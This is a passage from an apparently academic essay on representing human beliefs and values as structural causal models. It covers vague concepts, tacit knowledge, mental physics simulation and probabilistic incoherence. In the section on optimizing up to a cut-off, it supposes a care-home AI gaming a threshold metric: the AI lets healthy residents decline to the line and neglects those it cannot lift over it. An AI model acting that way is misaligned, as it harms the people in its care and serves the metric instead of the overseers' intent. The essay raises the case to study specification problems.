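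An SCM can represent the story by splitting B into two variables, one for whether Bea is on her way when Cam looks and one for whether she goes in the end. Icard accepts this but points out that the two English sentences mention no times. He relies on the intuition that both sentences are true and reports no survey of what people say. A defender of SCMs could answer that "Bea goes" changes its meaning from one sentence to the next. Either way, a model of the speaker that uses a standard SCM with one variable for Bea will get one of the two answers wrong.

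### Why the graph can be impossible to find

Icard defines X as a direct cause of Y if some experiment that changes X while holding every other variable fixed also changes Y. For the neighbours, this definition gives a graph with a loop. Whether Bea goes affects what Cam intends, which affects whether Cam goes, which affects what Bea intends, which affects whether Bea goes.

A reader can find those arrows in a minute, but no procedure can find them for every program. Suppose a program runs P on X and stores the result in Y, where P is any program that turns one number into another. Then X is a direct cause of Y exactly when P gives different results for at least two inputs. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program always returns the same result, so no general method can determine whether the arrow exists. A search through all pairs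 of settings will eventually find an arrow if there is one, but it may never end if there is none.

The result means that we can't always work out the graph a program defines, though small programs can still be understandable. One pair of interventions is enough to establish an arrow, but showing that an arrow is missing takes an argument about the whole program, and the causal Markov condition depends on the missing arrows.

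### SCMs with infinitely many variables

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) narrows the gap between fixed graphs and programs that build graphs by letting an SCM have infinitely many variables. In its example, an unknown number of aircraft make identical blips on a radar screen, and an operator may want to know whether any two would have been dangerously close if there had been five more aircraft. The SCM has a variable for, say, the position of the 77th aircraft, which takes the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77.

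They then prove that such SCMs are equivalent to programs under certain restrictions. The SCM must satisfy two:

- Every variable has a time, given by a whole number, and its equation uses only variables with earlier times.
- A single computable procedure gives the result of any of the equations, and another gives the time of any variable.

The program must satisfy four:

- It writes each variable at most once and never erases it.
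- It eventually gives every variable a value under any computable intervention.
- Holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
- Some computable assignment of times makes all influence run from earlier variables to later ones.

Every SCM of this kind has an equivalent program, which gives the same values under every computable intervention, and every such program has an equivalent SCM. Probabilities can then be added through exogenous variables in the SCM and random bits in the program. The program for the radar screen has an equivalent SCM of this kind, but the one for Bea and Cam doesn't, because holding Bea at the value she would have had anyway changes what Cam does, and because the influence between them is cyclic.

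This answers much of the objection that an SCM has a fixed list of variables. A finite rule can specify an infinite list, and Ibeling and Icard show that checking whether a set of what-if statements is consistent is no harder in principle than with finitely many variables, though whether one variable influences another can remain undecidable. But formalizing a person's beliefs this way requires assuming that a single rule, with a single order of events, underlies their answers to everything they could be asked.

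### Models for the question at hand

Wentworth, whose account of the pointers problem appeared earlier, supposes roughly that. An agent is part of the world, so its memory can't hold a full description of the world. But a short program can define an infinite list if it computes entries only when they're needed, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Wentworth thinks people's world models work this way, storing a generator and computing only the variables relevant to each question. Decisions need even less, because a person has to compare only what differs between the options. Someone may care about a stranger in Mumbai but never think of him when choosing what to do, because none of the options predictably affects him. Wentworth considers this clear from reflection on how people think, and he doesn't test it.

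Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, have built a working version of a related idea. An ideal reasoner would answer a question using everything she knows. Wong and colleagues propose that people pick out what seems relevant, build a small model M from it, and reason only within M. If K is all of a person's knowledge and τ is the problem, the hope is that

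P(answer | M) ≈ P(answer | τ, K)

Their system builds a small causal graph for each new problem. It uses Llama-3.1-70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, to translate the observations and questions into code, describe the relevant background in words, list the concepts with their dependencies, and write a matching probabilistic program. The system then answers the questions by running ordinary Bayesian inference on the program.

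To compare the system with people, Wong and colleagues wrote short stories reporting who had beaten whom in tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon. Participants answered eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy on particular occasions, and future matches, giving five guesses per question to show their uncertainty. In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that explained how strength and effort produce results. In the second, 80 people read versions that named these factors but left readers to infer how they affect results. In the third, 20 people made up remarks, such as ones about injuries or performance-enhancing drugs, that would have changed their own predictions, and another 20 judged the stories with the remarks added.

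The system's answers generally matched people's about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other. They also matched better than the same language model's answers when it responded directly or after reasoning in words. These results support the idea that small, explicit models help explain people's judgments. But the analyses compare the pooled answers of all participants with the pooled output of ten simulated ones, each with its own program, so a good match doesn't show that any individual had a single coherent model in mind. The language model also saw worked examples from the other two sports, so it had help deciding which variables a sporting story needs.

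### What people leave out

If people build models for particular questions, they should have trouble with details that were irrelevant to an earlier question. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in three experiments.

The first used a blicket machine and 482 participants. The objects were black or white, and cubes or cylinders. In the main versions, only one of these two features affected whether the machine lit up. After 16 rounds of predicting whether it would, participants had to pick out the object they had just seen. Only 45% chose correctly, while 30% chose an object that matched on the relevant feature but not on the irrelevant one. Mistakes about the relevant feature were rarer, although the difference was just short of statistical significance in the version where people saw the outcome of the last round. People who had played only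 two rounds, too few to learn the rule, remembered the object better. Some of the errors may have come from confusing the last round with earlier ones.

In the second experiment, 359 people predicted whether a cube sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. Two kinds of cube and two kinds of ramp together determined which of four positions the cube reached. In the main version, one of these two features was enough to tell whether the cube crossed the line. Participants watched every combination four times and then had to say exactly where each cube would stop. They were right 64% of the time for the two positions nearest the line and 52% for the two farther away. When the right answer was next to the line, their errors favored the other position on the same side over the equally close one across the line, by an estimated 90% to 10%. Shin and colleagues had expected no such bias after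 only four rounds, but they found it there too, at 73%. People may have learned this rule very quickly.

Neither experiment shows that people had *causal* models, since a learned link such as "red cubes cross" would produce the same errors. Shin and colleagues designed the third experiment, with 239 participants, to distinguish causal models from learned links. People saw only a picture of the cube on the ramp and another of where it ended up, always to the right. For half of them the ramp sloped down to the right, so the cube could have slid. For the other half it sloped up to the right, so something must have pushed the cube. Both groups learned to predict about equally well, reaching around 80% accuracy by the end, and the researchers then turned the ramp round.

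Of the 120 people who had seen the natural slope, 95 answered as if cubes slide downhill. The other 119 split into 45 who answered as if the ramp itself drives cubes upwards, 27 as if an unseen agent pushes them towards the line, 7 as if they slide down, and 40 who fitted none of these stories consistently. A model that infers one of the three stories from the pictures reproduced the split, while a regression on the visible features did not. The overall fits were close, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96, though the regression had 16 adjustable parameters and the causal model had 7. The experiment shows that people can see the same evidence, predict equally well, and still disagree about what would happen if something changed. It doesn't explain how people come up with the stories, because Shin and colleagues wrote all three themselves.

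### One model or a generator of small ones

Someone who formalizes a person's beliefs with Wentworth's lazy evaluation gets a single model, written as a lazily evaluated program. It may never compute most of its variables, but its answers to different questions are as consistent as if it had computed every variable. Wong and colleagues' synthesis builds a separate model for each question, and nothing guarantees that two of these models agree where they overlap.

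The experiments with ramps are some evidence against a complete standing model. If people had stored where every cube stopped and just hadn't needed to look it up, they should have been able to answer the surprise question, but often they couldn't. Shin and colleagues can't tell, though, whether people failed to store the detail or to retrieve it. Forgetting the colour of a ramp is also weak evidence about the model held by a family that has known Grandmother for decades. People clearly did know some things beforehand, such as that things slide downhill, and this knowledge shaped the stories they told. They may keep general knowledge and habits for assembling graphs, and build most of the graphs afresh.

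With a generator, finding a separate abstraction map from the AI's model to each small model would not be enough. A family asking whether the medicine will help Grandmother may build a model in which "well" means free of infection. When they ask whether she can come to a wedding, "well" may depend on her hip and her spirits. Correct maps to both models could still leave the AI with two different targets when it has to keep her well. The maps would also have to specify which variables in different small models are the same.

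The map would also have to cover models that the person hasn't built yet. A family that has never thought of face powder has no variable for it. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues want could give the right value for Grandmother's health and leave out the powder, although the family would add it to their model as soon as anyone mentioned it. To cover such cases, we would have to know what the generator would build after the family learned each of the many things that the AI knows and they don't. How a question is put may also change the result. When Shin and colleagues moved the finish line by one position in their second experiment, people who had watched essentially the same clips confused different positions.

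## Vague and graded concepts as variables

Every variable in an SCM has one definite value in each situation. In the family's model, W is 0 or 1, so Grandmother is either well or not. But many words for what people care about, such as "well", "friend" and "harm", have borderline cases, better and worse examples, and meanings that shift with context. For example, a state of health that counts as "well" at ninety would be worrying at thirty.

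### How people sort borderline cases

Psychologists began to measure this in the 1970s. Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list the attributes of members of everyday categories. The members that other people had rated most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with members of contrasting categories. For example, a robin flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do, while a penguin does none of these and swims, as fish do.

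A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but everyone agrees that it is one. With other items, people are unsure whether they belong to the category at all. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes a 1979 study by the psychologist James Hampton in which people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges. Hampton found no gap between members and non-members.

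In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge whether items belonged to categories, using 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit", in two sessions some weeks apart. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and stuck to their answers. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. According to the textbook, they reversed up to 22% of their judgments on borderline items.

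*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) reanalysed 482 of these pairs. For 324 of them, between 5% and 95% of the answers were yes. The lists deliberately ran from clear members to clear non-members, so we can't infer from this what share of ordinary words is vague. The correlation between an item's typicality and its share of yes answers was 0.89. The 36 main exceptions included whales, which got fewer yes answers as fish than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes, which got more as fruit, probably because people know things about them beyond their surface features.

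A single scale of similarity can account for most of this. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) proposes that people judge how similar an item is to their idea of the category and say it belongs if the similarity passes a threshold, which varies. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, but the probability that people say the item belongs levels off at 1. Robins and penguins both pass the threshold for birds, but robins pass it by more, so they are more typical.

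If 60% of a sample say that chess is a sport, each person might be wavering, with a 0.6 chance of saying yes on any given day, or 60% might firmly believe it and 40% firmly deny it. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their own answers less often than they disagreed with one another, and Hampton concludes that answers vary both within and between people. Anyone formalizing one person's concept therefore can't infer that person's threshold from a survey of other people.

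### Four ways to write "well"

Suppose we replace the family's yes-or-no judgment with a health score x from 0 to 100. The family would never call Grandmother well at 40 or below, would always call her well at 80 or above, and would hesitate in between. The score is a simplification, since nobody rates health on a single scale that combines infections, hip problems and mood.

The simplest treatment is a sharp cut-off:

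W = 1 if x ≥ 60, and W = 0 otherwise

With a cut-off at 60, a tenth of a point matters only at 60. Hampton recalls an old paradox about height: a man one metre tall isn't tall, and adding a tenth of a millimetre can't make him tall, so by repeating the step we can prove that no man is tall. A cut-off blocks the argument by making one step fail, but no family could say why that step should come at 60 and not at 61.

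Fuzzy sets, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, let membership come in degrees. Between 40 and 80 we can write

m(x) = (x − 40) / 40

with m = 0 below that range and m = 1 above it. "Not well" has degree 1 − m, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. At x=60, "she is well and she is not well" then comes out half true, and so does "she is well or she is not well". Logicians want 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Hampton suggests that people sometimes read such sentences in ways that are not plainly false, and a family might indeed say of Grandmother that she is and she isn't. Critics have also asked what could justify a degree of 0.85 over one of 0.91. Hampton replies that people could have asked the same about temperature before anyone had a thermometer, though he concedes that nobody has yet built the equivalent for concepts.

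A third treatment keeps W sharp and makes the threshold θ uncertain. With θ uniform between 40 and 80,

P(W=1 given x) = P(θ ≤ x) = (x − 40) / 40

so the probability that she is well at x=70 is 30/40, or 0.75. The curve is the same as for the fuzzy set, but "well and not well" now has probability 0, because each possible threshold gives one verdict. This also fits easily into an SCM, as θ is just one more exogenous variable. It even supports counterfactuals. If the family learns from someone whose usage they trust that Grandmother is unwell at 60, then θ must be above 60, and the probability that she would be well at 70 falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

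The linguist Daniel Lassiter builds on the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that a person's linguistic habits select "not a point but a fuzzy region in the space of precise languages". In the version he developed with the psychologist Noah Goodman, a listener who hears "tall" infers the threshold θ and the person's height together. A very low threshold would make the word uninformative, and a very high one would probably make it false. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) suggest that such accounts might perform better if they included some threshold conventions from semantic theory, so the inference may not fully determine θ.

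The problem with the treatment is that it represents a borderline case as ignorance. A doctor can find out the value of x, but if the family already knows that x is 60, no further test would reveal whether Grandmother is well. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries, but that nobody can discover them.

The fourth treatment, supervaluation, uses the whole set of admissible thresholds, here every number strictly between 40 and 80, without weighting them. A statement is true if it holds for every threshold in the set, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither. "Grandmother is well" is true at a score of 85, false at 30, and neither at 60, but "she is well or she is not well" is true at any score. Hampton objects that supervaluation replaces one vague boundary with two, the lower and upper limits of the set.

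### A borderline case and a gamble

The formalizations differ in how they handle uncertainty about Grandmother's condition. Suppose one medical treatment would certainly leave her at 60, while another would leave her at 40 or 80 with equal probability.

| Way of writing "well" | Certain score of 60 | Even gamble between 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off at 61 | 0 | 0.5 |
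| Degree of membership | 0.5 | 0 or 1, averaging 0.5 |
| Uncertain threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set of admissible thresholds | 1 for thresholds up to 60, 0 for higher ones | 0.5 for every threshold |

If the threshold is uncertain, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.5 × u(1) + 0.5 × u(0), where u(1) is the utility of her being well and u(0) is the utility of her being unwell. So no utility function defined on W can rank one treatment above the other. But the family might feel strongly about the choice, since one treatment leaves her somewhat frail and the other might leave her seriously ill.

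Cut-offs can distinguish the prospects, but moving the line by one point reverses the preference. Degrees of membership can also distinguish them if the family values a half-well Grandmother at something other than half the value of a well one. If they value her at 0.7, the certain 60 beats the gamble by 0.7 to 0.5. But they must then assign a value to every degree, which is nearly the same as valuing x directly, and they no longer need the word "well".

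The set of thresholds preserves the distinction best. The gamble is a matter of chance wherever the line is drawn, while the borderline case depends on where it is drawn. But the set doesn't determine which to choose, because the certain 60 is better than the gamble for some thresholds and worse for others. A credal set, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one, has the same drawback. The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee reduced the set of thresholds to a single number by taking the share of admissible ways of drawing the line that make a statement true. If the doubtful heights run from 170 to 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2. By the same method, Grandmother is well to degree 0.75 at a score of 70 and 0.5 at 60, so the certain 60 ties with the gamble again.

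Hampton raises a more serious objection, which also applies to the uncertain threshold. Both treatments assume that cases are ordered, so that anyone who is well at 60 is also well at 70. In an experiment on colours between blue and purple, he and his colleagues found only 8 violations of such an order in nearly 6,000 trials. But when he asked people to categorize two borderline items from an everyday category together, the two answers were practically independent. No scale ranks olives and pumpkins as fruit the way height ranks men. "Well" is probably more like "fruit" in this respect, because a bad hip and low spirits lie on different scales, and people may weigh them differently on different occasions.

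### Concepts with causes inside them

All four treatments start from a measure of how closely something resembles a clear case. Causal-model theory, which Bob Rehder and Reid Hastie developed around 2001, starts from people's beliefs about how a category's features cause one another. In *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* (2001), Rehder proposes that people classify an object as a member to the extent that the category's causal model is likely to produce its features. Membership rises with P(f given K), where f is the object's pattern of features and K is the category's model.

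Suppose someone's model of birds says that 90% are light, that 95% of the light ones fly, and that 10% of the heavy ones do. The four possible patterns then have these probabilities:

- Light and flying: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.
- Heavy and grounded: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Light and grounded: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- Heavy and flying: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Counting typical features would rank the heavy, grounded bird last, since it has neither feature. The causal model ranks it second, because its weight explains why it doesn't fly, while a light bird that stays on the ground needs another explanation.

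People seem to use such knowledge when they classify. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* reports that telling people about causal relations between features changed their judgments of membership much more than their judgments of similarity. It is less clear whether people look for a hidden cause behind the features. *The Essence of Categories* (1998), a dissertation on categories organized around one central feature, found that people classified by an essence whether that feature caused the others or the others caused it. Hampton's earlier experiments suggest that people do not classify by essences. When he described an offspring of two zebras that looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet, only a third of the participants said that it was really a zebra.

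If the theory is even partly right, "well" may be a small model rather than a single node. In that model, a good appetite might give Grandmother energy, which gets her out of the house, which keeps up her spirits. Calling her well would then mean that she fits this pattern, and a Grandmother who eats heartily but never leaves her chair would be a doubtful case even if her average score were high. An abstraction map would need a counterpart for the whole pattern, including its arrows, whereas the family's original model needed only a value for W. It is also unclear what it would mean to set such a variable from outside.

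"Appetite" and "energy" are vague too, so unpacking "well" into a causal model moves the question of cut-offs to its parts. The unpacking has to stop somewhere, because, as *How Categories Shape Causality* points out, nobody can notice that smoking causes heart disease without first sorting events into cases of smoking and cases of heart disease.

### Optimizing up to the line

A cut-off is harmless for many purposes. Writing W=1 if x ≥ 60 adds a decision that the family never made, but the decision rarely matters if nearly everyone they know scores below 30 or above 90. Every threshold between 40 and 80 classifies those people the same way, which may be why the family never had to choose one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* relies on something similar when it keeps to unambiguous questions.

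An optimizer can make the choice of cut-off matter. Suppose an AI manages a care home and rates itself by the number of residents who are well, defined as scoring at least 60. A month of extra nursing could raise one resident from 59 to 60 or another from 20 to 55. The AI picks the first, because only that adds to the count. If it also saves money wherever the count allows, it will let the residents at 90 decline to 60 and spend nothing on those it can't raise to 60. A large part of the home will then sit at exactly 60, and none of those residents would count as well if the modeller had set the cut-off at 61.

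Spreading the threshold evenly between 40 and 80 removes the jump at 60. The nursing month now adds 0.025 for the first resident and 0.375 for the second, which looks much more sensible. But raising someone from 5 to 40 or letting someone slip from 100 to 80 still leaves the score unchanged. If every point of health takes the same resources to gain, the AI will either bring a resident to 80 or do nothing for them. Counting only residents who are well on every admissible threshold also makes 80 the target, because that rule is in practice a cut-off at 80. The family said 80 was certainly enough when they were thinking of an ordinary old lady with a few complaints, but nobody asked them whether it would do as a target for everyone in the building.

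## Knowledge people have but cannot state

A family needs a health score before it can set a threshold on one. In practice, Grandmother's daughter opens the door and sees that her mother is tired, but can't say what she noticed in her mother's face. This is perceptual knowledge. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle or help a stiff old woman out of a low chair. The word "tacit" best fits a judgment whose grounds the person can't give, such as a nurse's sense that something is wrong with a patient whose chart looks normal, though people often use it for perceptual and procedural knowledge in general.

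The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the view that a skilled person first consults a rule and then applies it. People can consult a rule well or badly, so on that view they would have to consult another rule first, and so on without end, and could never act.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, held that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples is the cyclist, who stays upright by steering towards the side on which she is falling. The curve that balances a lean of angle θ at speed v has the radius

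r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 5 degrees, that is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half the speed. Riders manage this without the formula, and learning the formula teaches nobody to ride.

If Ryle is right, a skill need not contain hidden rules for a modeller to write down. Polanyi thought that people rely on clues they aren't attending to, and someone else might be able to identify those clues. Asking the person directly is unlikely to be enough. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, count perception and motor learning among the many mental processes that people can't consciously access.

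### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people are often wrong about their own reasons. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

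They argue that people who explain a judgment consult a theory about what usually causes such judgments. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional effect. Readers who hadn't seen it predicted almost the same influence. Reading the description therefore seems to have taught people little about its influence that they couldn't have guessed.

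People can even get the direction of causation backwards. Students who watched a teacher behave coldly found his looks and accent irritating, while most of those who watched the same teacher behave warmly found them attractive. The first group said that his looks and accent had made them dislike him.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also grant that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the reasons people gave may have mattered more than the hidden influence. Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence of some introspective access. *Telling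 Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

Even a modest version of the result implies that when the daughter says "it's her eyes", she may be reporting a theory about how people recognize tiredness. That theory is a causal model she holds, but it describes her own judgment and may be wrong. If a modeller adds a variable for the eyes because she said so, that variable may play no part in how she recognizes tiredness.

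### How a zip works

People also overestimate how well they understand causes outside their own minds. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. After trying to explain the items, they rated their understanding lower. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect.

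Later work found the effect in experts as well as novices. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found it in children, in two studies with 48 from each of three school grades. The reason ratings fall is less certain. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an *unrelated* phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people may be lowering a general estimate of themselves without having found a particular gap in their knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who hear "How does this work?" often take it as a question about how to use the thing. If so, someone who rates her understanding of zips highly may be accurately rating how well she can use one.

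*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) says that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, on which they build fuller theories as they need them. This fits the picture of a generator that assembles small models when somebody asks a question. It also means that a modeller who presses the family to explain how the medicine works will probably get a mechanism, and that the family will have formed some of its arrows during that conversation.

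### A physics engine in the head

People see that a stack of objects is about to fall about as readily as they see its colours, as Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, point out. The main formal proposal for this sort of knowledge comes from Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. They propose that the mind contains something like the physics engine of a video game, a program that moves objects forward in small steps of time by approximate rules. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model works as follows:

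1. Take the true positions of the blocks and add random errors with standard deviation σ, because people see positions imprecisely.
2. Add a small random push, whose size depends on φ, for a draught or a knock.
3. Run the engine forward and record the share of blocks that fall.
4. Repeat k times and average.

In symbols, the judgment is

J = (1/k) Σ_i f(S(x_i, e_i))

where x_i is the arrangement at the start of run i, e_i is the push, S is the engine and f is the share of blocks that fall.

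A single block will stay put on a table if its centre is a tenth of the block's width inside the edge. With σ at a fifth of the width and no push, the simulated centre lies beyond the edge, and the block falls, in 31% of runs on average. Someone who ran only five simulations would see no fall about 16% of the time and would then feel quite safe.

In the first experiment, 13 people judged 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, on a scale from 1 to 7. With the best-fitting values (σ at a fifth of a block's shorter side and φ at a light tap), the model's answers correlated at 0.92 with people's average judgments. With exact physics, which has no errors and no pushes, the correlation was 0.64. One tower stood, but almost any small change would have brought it down, and people rated it among the least stable.

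With the same settings, the model then predicted which way towers would fall, to within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of them. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's judgments of stability if it accounted for weight, and 0.63 if it did not. Battaglia and colleagues estimate from the variation in people's answers that people run only three to seven simulations per judgment. They also tested whether people might be using features such as a tower's height without any simulation, but this explanation did worse in every experiment.

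This is encouraging for somebody formalizing a world model, because the knowledge has the form of an SCM even though nobody can state it. The errors and pushes are the outside inputs, the engine's rules are the equations, and taking away a block is an intervention. But the engine's variables are positions and speeds at each instant, and don't include "precarious". The equations needn't be those of real physics either. Ullman and colleagues (2017) note that game engines are designed to produce results that look natural, whether or not they match physical reality.

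Good predictions also don't establish where the randomness belongs. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* places it in people's representation of gravity, whereas Battaglia's group had placed it in perception and external forces. The two models can make the same predictions about ordinary towers but different ones about an intervention. For example, telling someone exactly where every block is would remove perceptual errors but not uncertainty about gravity.

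### Where simulation has trouble

If people estimate probabilities by counting simulated runs, they should never judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of physical scenes and asked for the probability of a single event or of a pair. The 60 participants in the first experiment consistently rated pairs as more likely than single events in the same scenes. A second experiment with 180 people extended the result. This error is the conjunction fallacy, which is familiar from verbal puzzles, but some philosophers and psychologists had expected physical intuition to avoid it.

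Bass and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. A question about two events can bring in an object that a question about one of them leaves out. The two answers then come from different simulations and can conflict, as can answers from any small models built for separate questions. This explains the size of the error, but a modeller who accepts it also needs the rule by which people judge what is relevant.

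*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* tried several new tasks and found the fallacy in some but not others. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who worked on *Broken Physics*, and the psychologist Gary Marcus have argued that simulation is often the wrong tool, because people draw many physical conclusions from far too little information to run a simulation. For example, anyone can tell that pills in a closed box will stay there during a taxi ride across town, without knowing how many pills there are or which road the taxi will take. A general rule about closed boxes is enough to reach this conclusion, whereas a simulator would need some value for each of these details before it could start.

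Brain scans offer some support for simulation. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports that regions associated with physical reasoning respond more strongly to unstable scenes than to stable ones, as one would expect if unstable scenes gave people more to simulate. People probably use both simulation and rules, in which case the formal model needs the simulation engine, the rules and an account of when people switch between them.

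### Functions nobody can read

Physics is a favourable case, because engineers had already written the equations down. Nobody has done so for faces. The original Grandmother model links her health to her looks by a rule with two numbers, 0.9 and 0.3. We could replace L with the whole picture that reaches the daughter's eyes:

picture = g(W, N)

Here g is a function that a neural network has learned from photographs, with perhaps millions of parameters, and N covers the light, her mood and whatever else affects a face. The model is still an SCM, and do(W=1) still has a definite result, which is a range of pictures of a healthy Grandmother.

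However, we can no longer tell by inspecting g whether it makes much use of her eyes, and we cannot intervene on the eyes alone because g has no variable for them. Two learned functions could also produce the same pictures with the same frequencies but give different answers about how this particular tired woman would look if she were well, as the two rules for L did.

The nurse's unease can enter the model as a single variable with a track record in place of reasons. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that she feels uneasy about 60% of patients who are unwell and 5% of those who are well. Her unease then raises the probability that Grandmother is unwell from 0.088 to

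(0.6 × 0.088) / (0.6 × 0.088 + 0.05 × 0.912) = 0.54

A tired face raises it only to 0.22. A model that omitted the nurse's judgment because she can't explain it would discard the best evidence available. However, her track record covers only patients like those she has seen, and if she is unknowingly responding to pallor, face powder will mislead her too.

A skill can be represented as a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. For the cyclist, s is her lean and speed, and a is a turn of the handlebars. A policy doesn't specify what the turn will do, so it contains no causal belief to extract. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note that some machine-learning systems acquire adaptive behaviour this way, with no explicit internal model. But they also describe learning to ride as internalizing a model of the dynamics of balance,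 so cycling may involve more than a policy. One test would be to hang a heavy bag on the handlebars. A rider with a model could adjust for the weight immediately, while a rider with only a policy would wobble until she had learned a new one.

### What a list of statable variables leaves out

A model limited to variables the family can name would leave out the daughter's ability to see whether Grandmother is well, the nurse's unease, and everyone's knack with the low chair. Much of this loss is harmless for describing values. The family wants Grandmother to be well, and their way of recognizing it is only a means, so an AI with a good blood test could do without the daughter's ability.

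Relying on a word can do harm when people can identify what it refers to only by recognizing it. Suppose the family wants her to be "herself again". If pressed, they mention her sleep, appetite and temper, but those reasons may be partly guesswork, like the readers' account of the messy crib. An AI could bring all three up to standard, and the daughter might open the door and still see no improvement. The AI would then have missed the part of the concept that the family cared about but couldn't state.

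Lange and Kording argue more broadly that causal knowledge is one part of a much larger store. Someone's concept of a bicycle includes wheels and gears, but also what bicycles typically look like, how they relate to other forms of transport, and memories of learning to ride. People often value such things. If a grandmother's late husband built her kitchen table, the family would mind if somebody swapped it for a perfect copy, even though the copy would be just as useful. An SCM can have a variable for which table it is, but if that variable affects nothing anyone could observe, a modeller can't learn of it from the family's predictions, only from what they want.

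Adding the parts people can't state as learned functions can also add their biases to the model. The students who found the cold teacher's accent irritating couldn't report the basis for their judgment either. The nurse's unease may respond both to infection and to whether a patient has been rude to her. A network trained on her verdicts would reproduce both influences, and nobody could separate them by reading its parameters. They would have to test the network on polite and rude patients whose state of health they already knew.

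## Inconsistent probabilities and how they are repaired

Suppose a family has agreed on the variables and arrows of its model, and a modeller now asks for probabilities. An SCM has one probability distribution over its outside inputs, and that distribution determines the probability of every statement about the variables. The modeller has only the family's credences, which are their degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent if they satisfy the laws of probability, but people's credences often don't.

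### Linda, and deaths from natural causes

The best-known violation is the conjunction fallacy, which people also made about physical scenes. It is the error of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

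In another group, 57% still rated the conjunction higher when the other statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The new wording was meant to stop students from taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, as the first group might have done. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the conjunction. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, with 36% making the error. But on average, 91% of practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too.

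Later researchers had more success disputing the size of the effect than its existence. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments that used bets or added "A and not B" as an option, which found error rates between 10% and 50%. The rate falls to between 20% and 40% when people are asked how many women in a group like Linda would fit each description. The wording of the original question probably accounts for much of the 85%.

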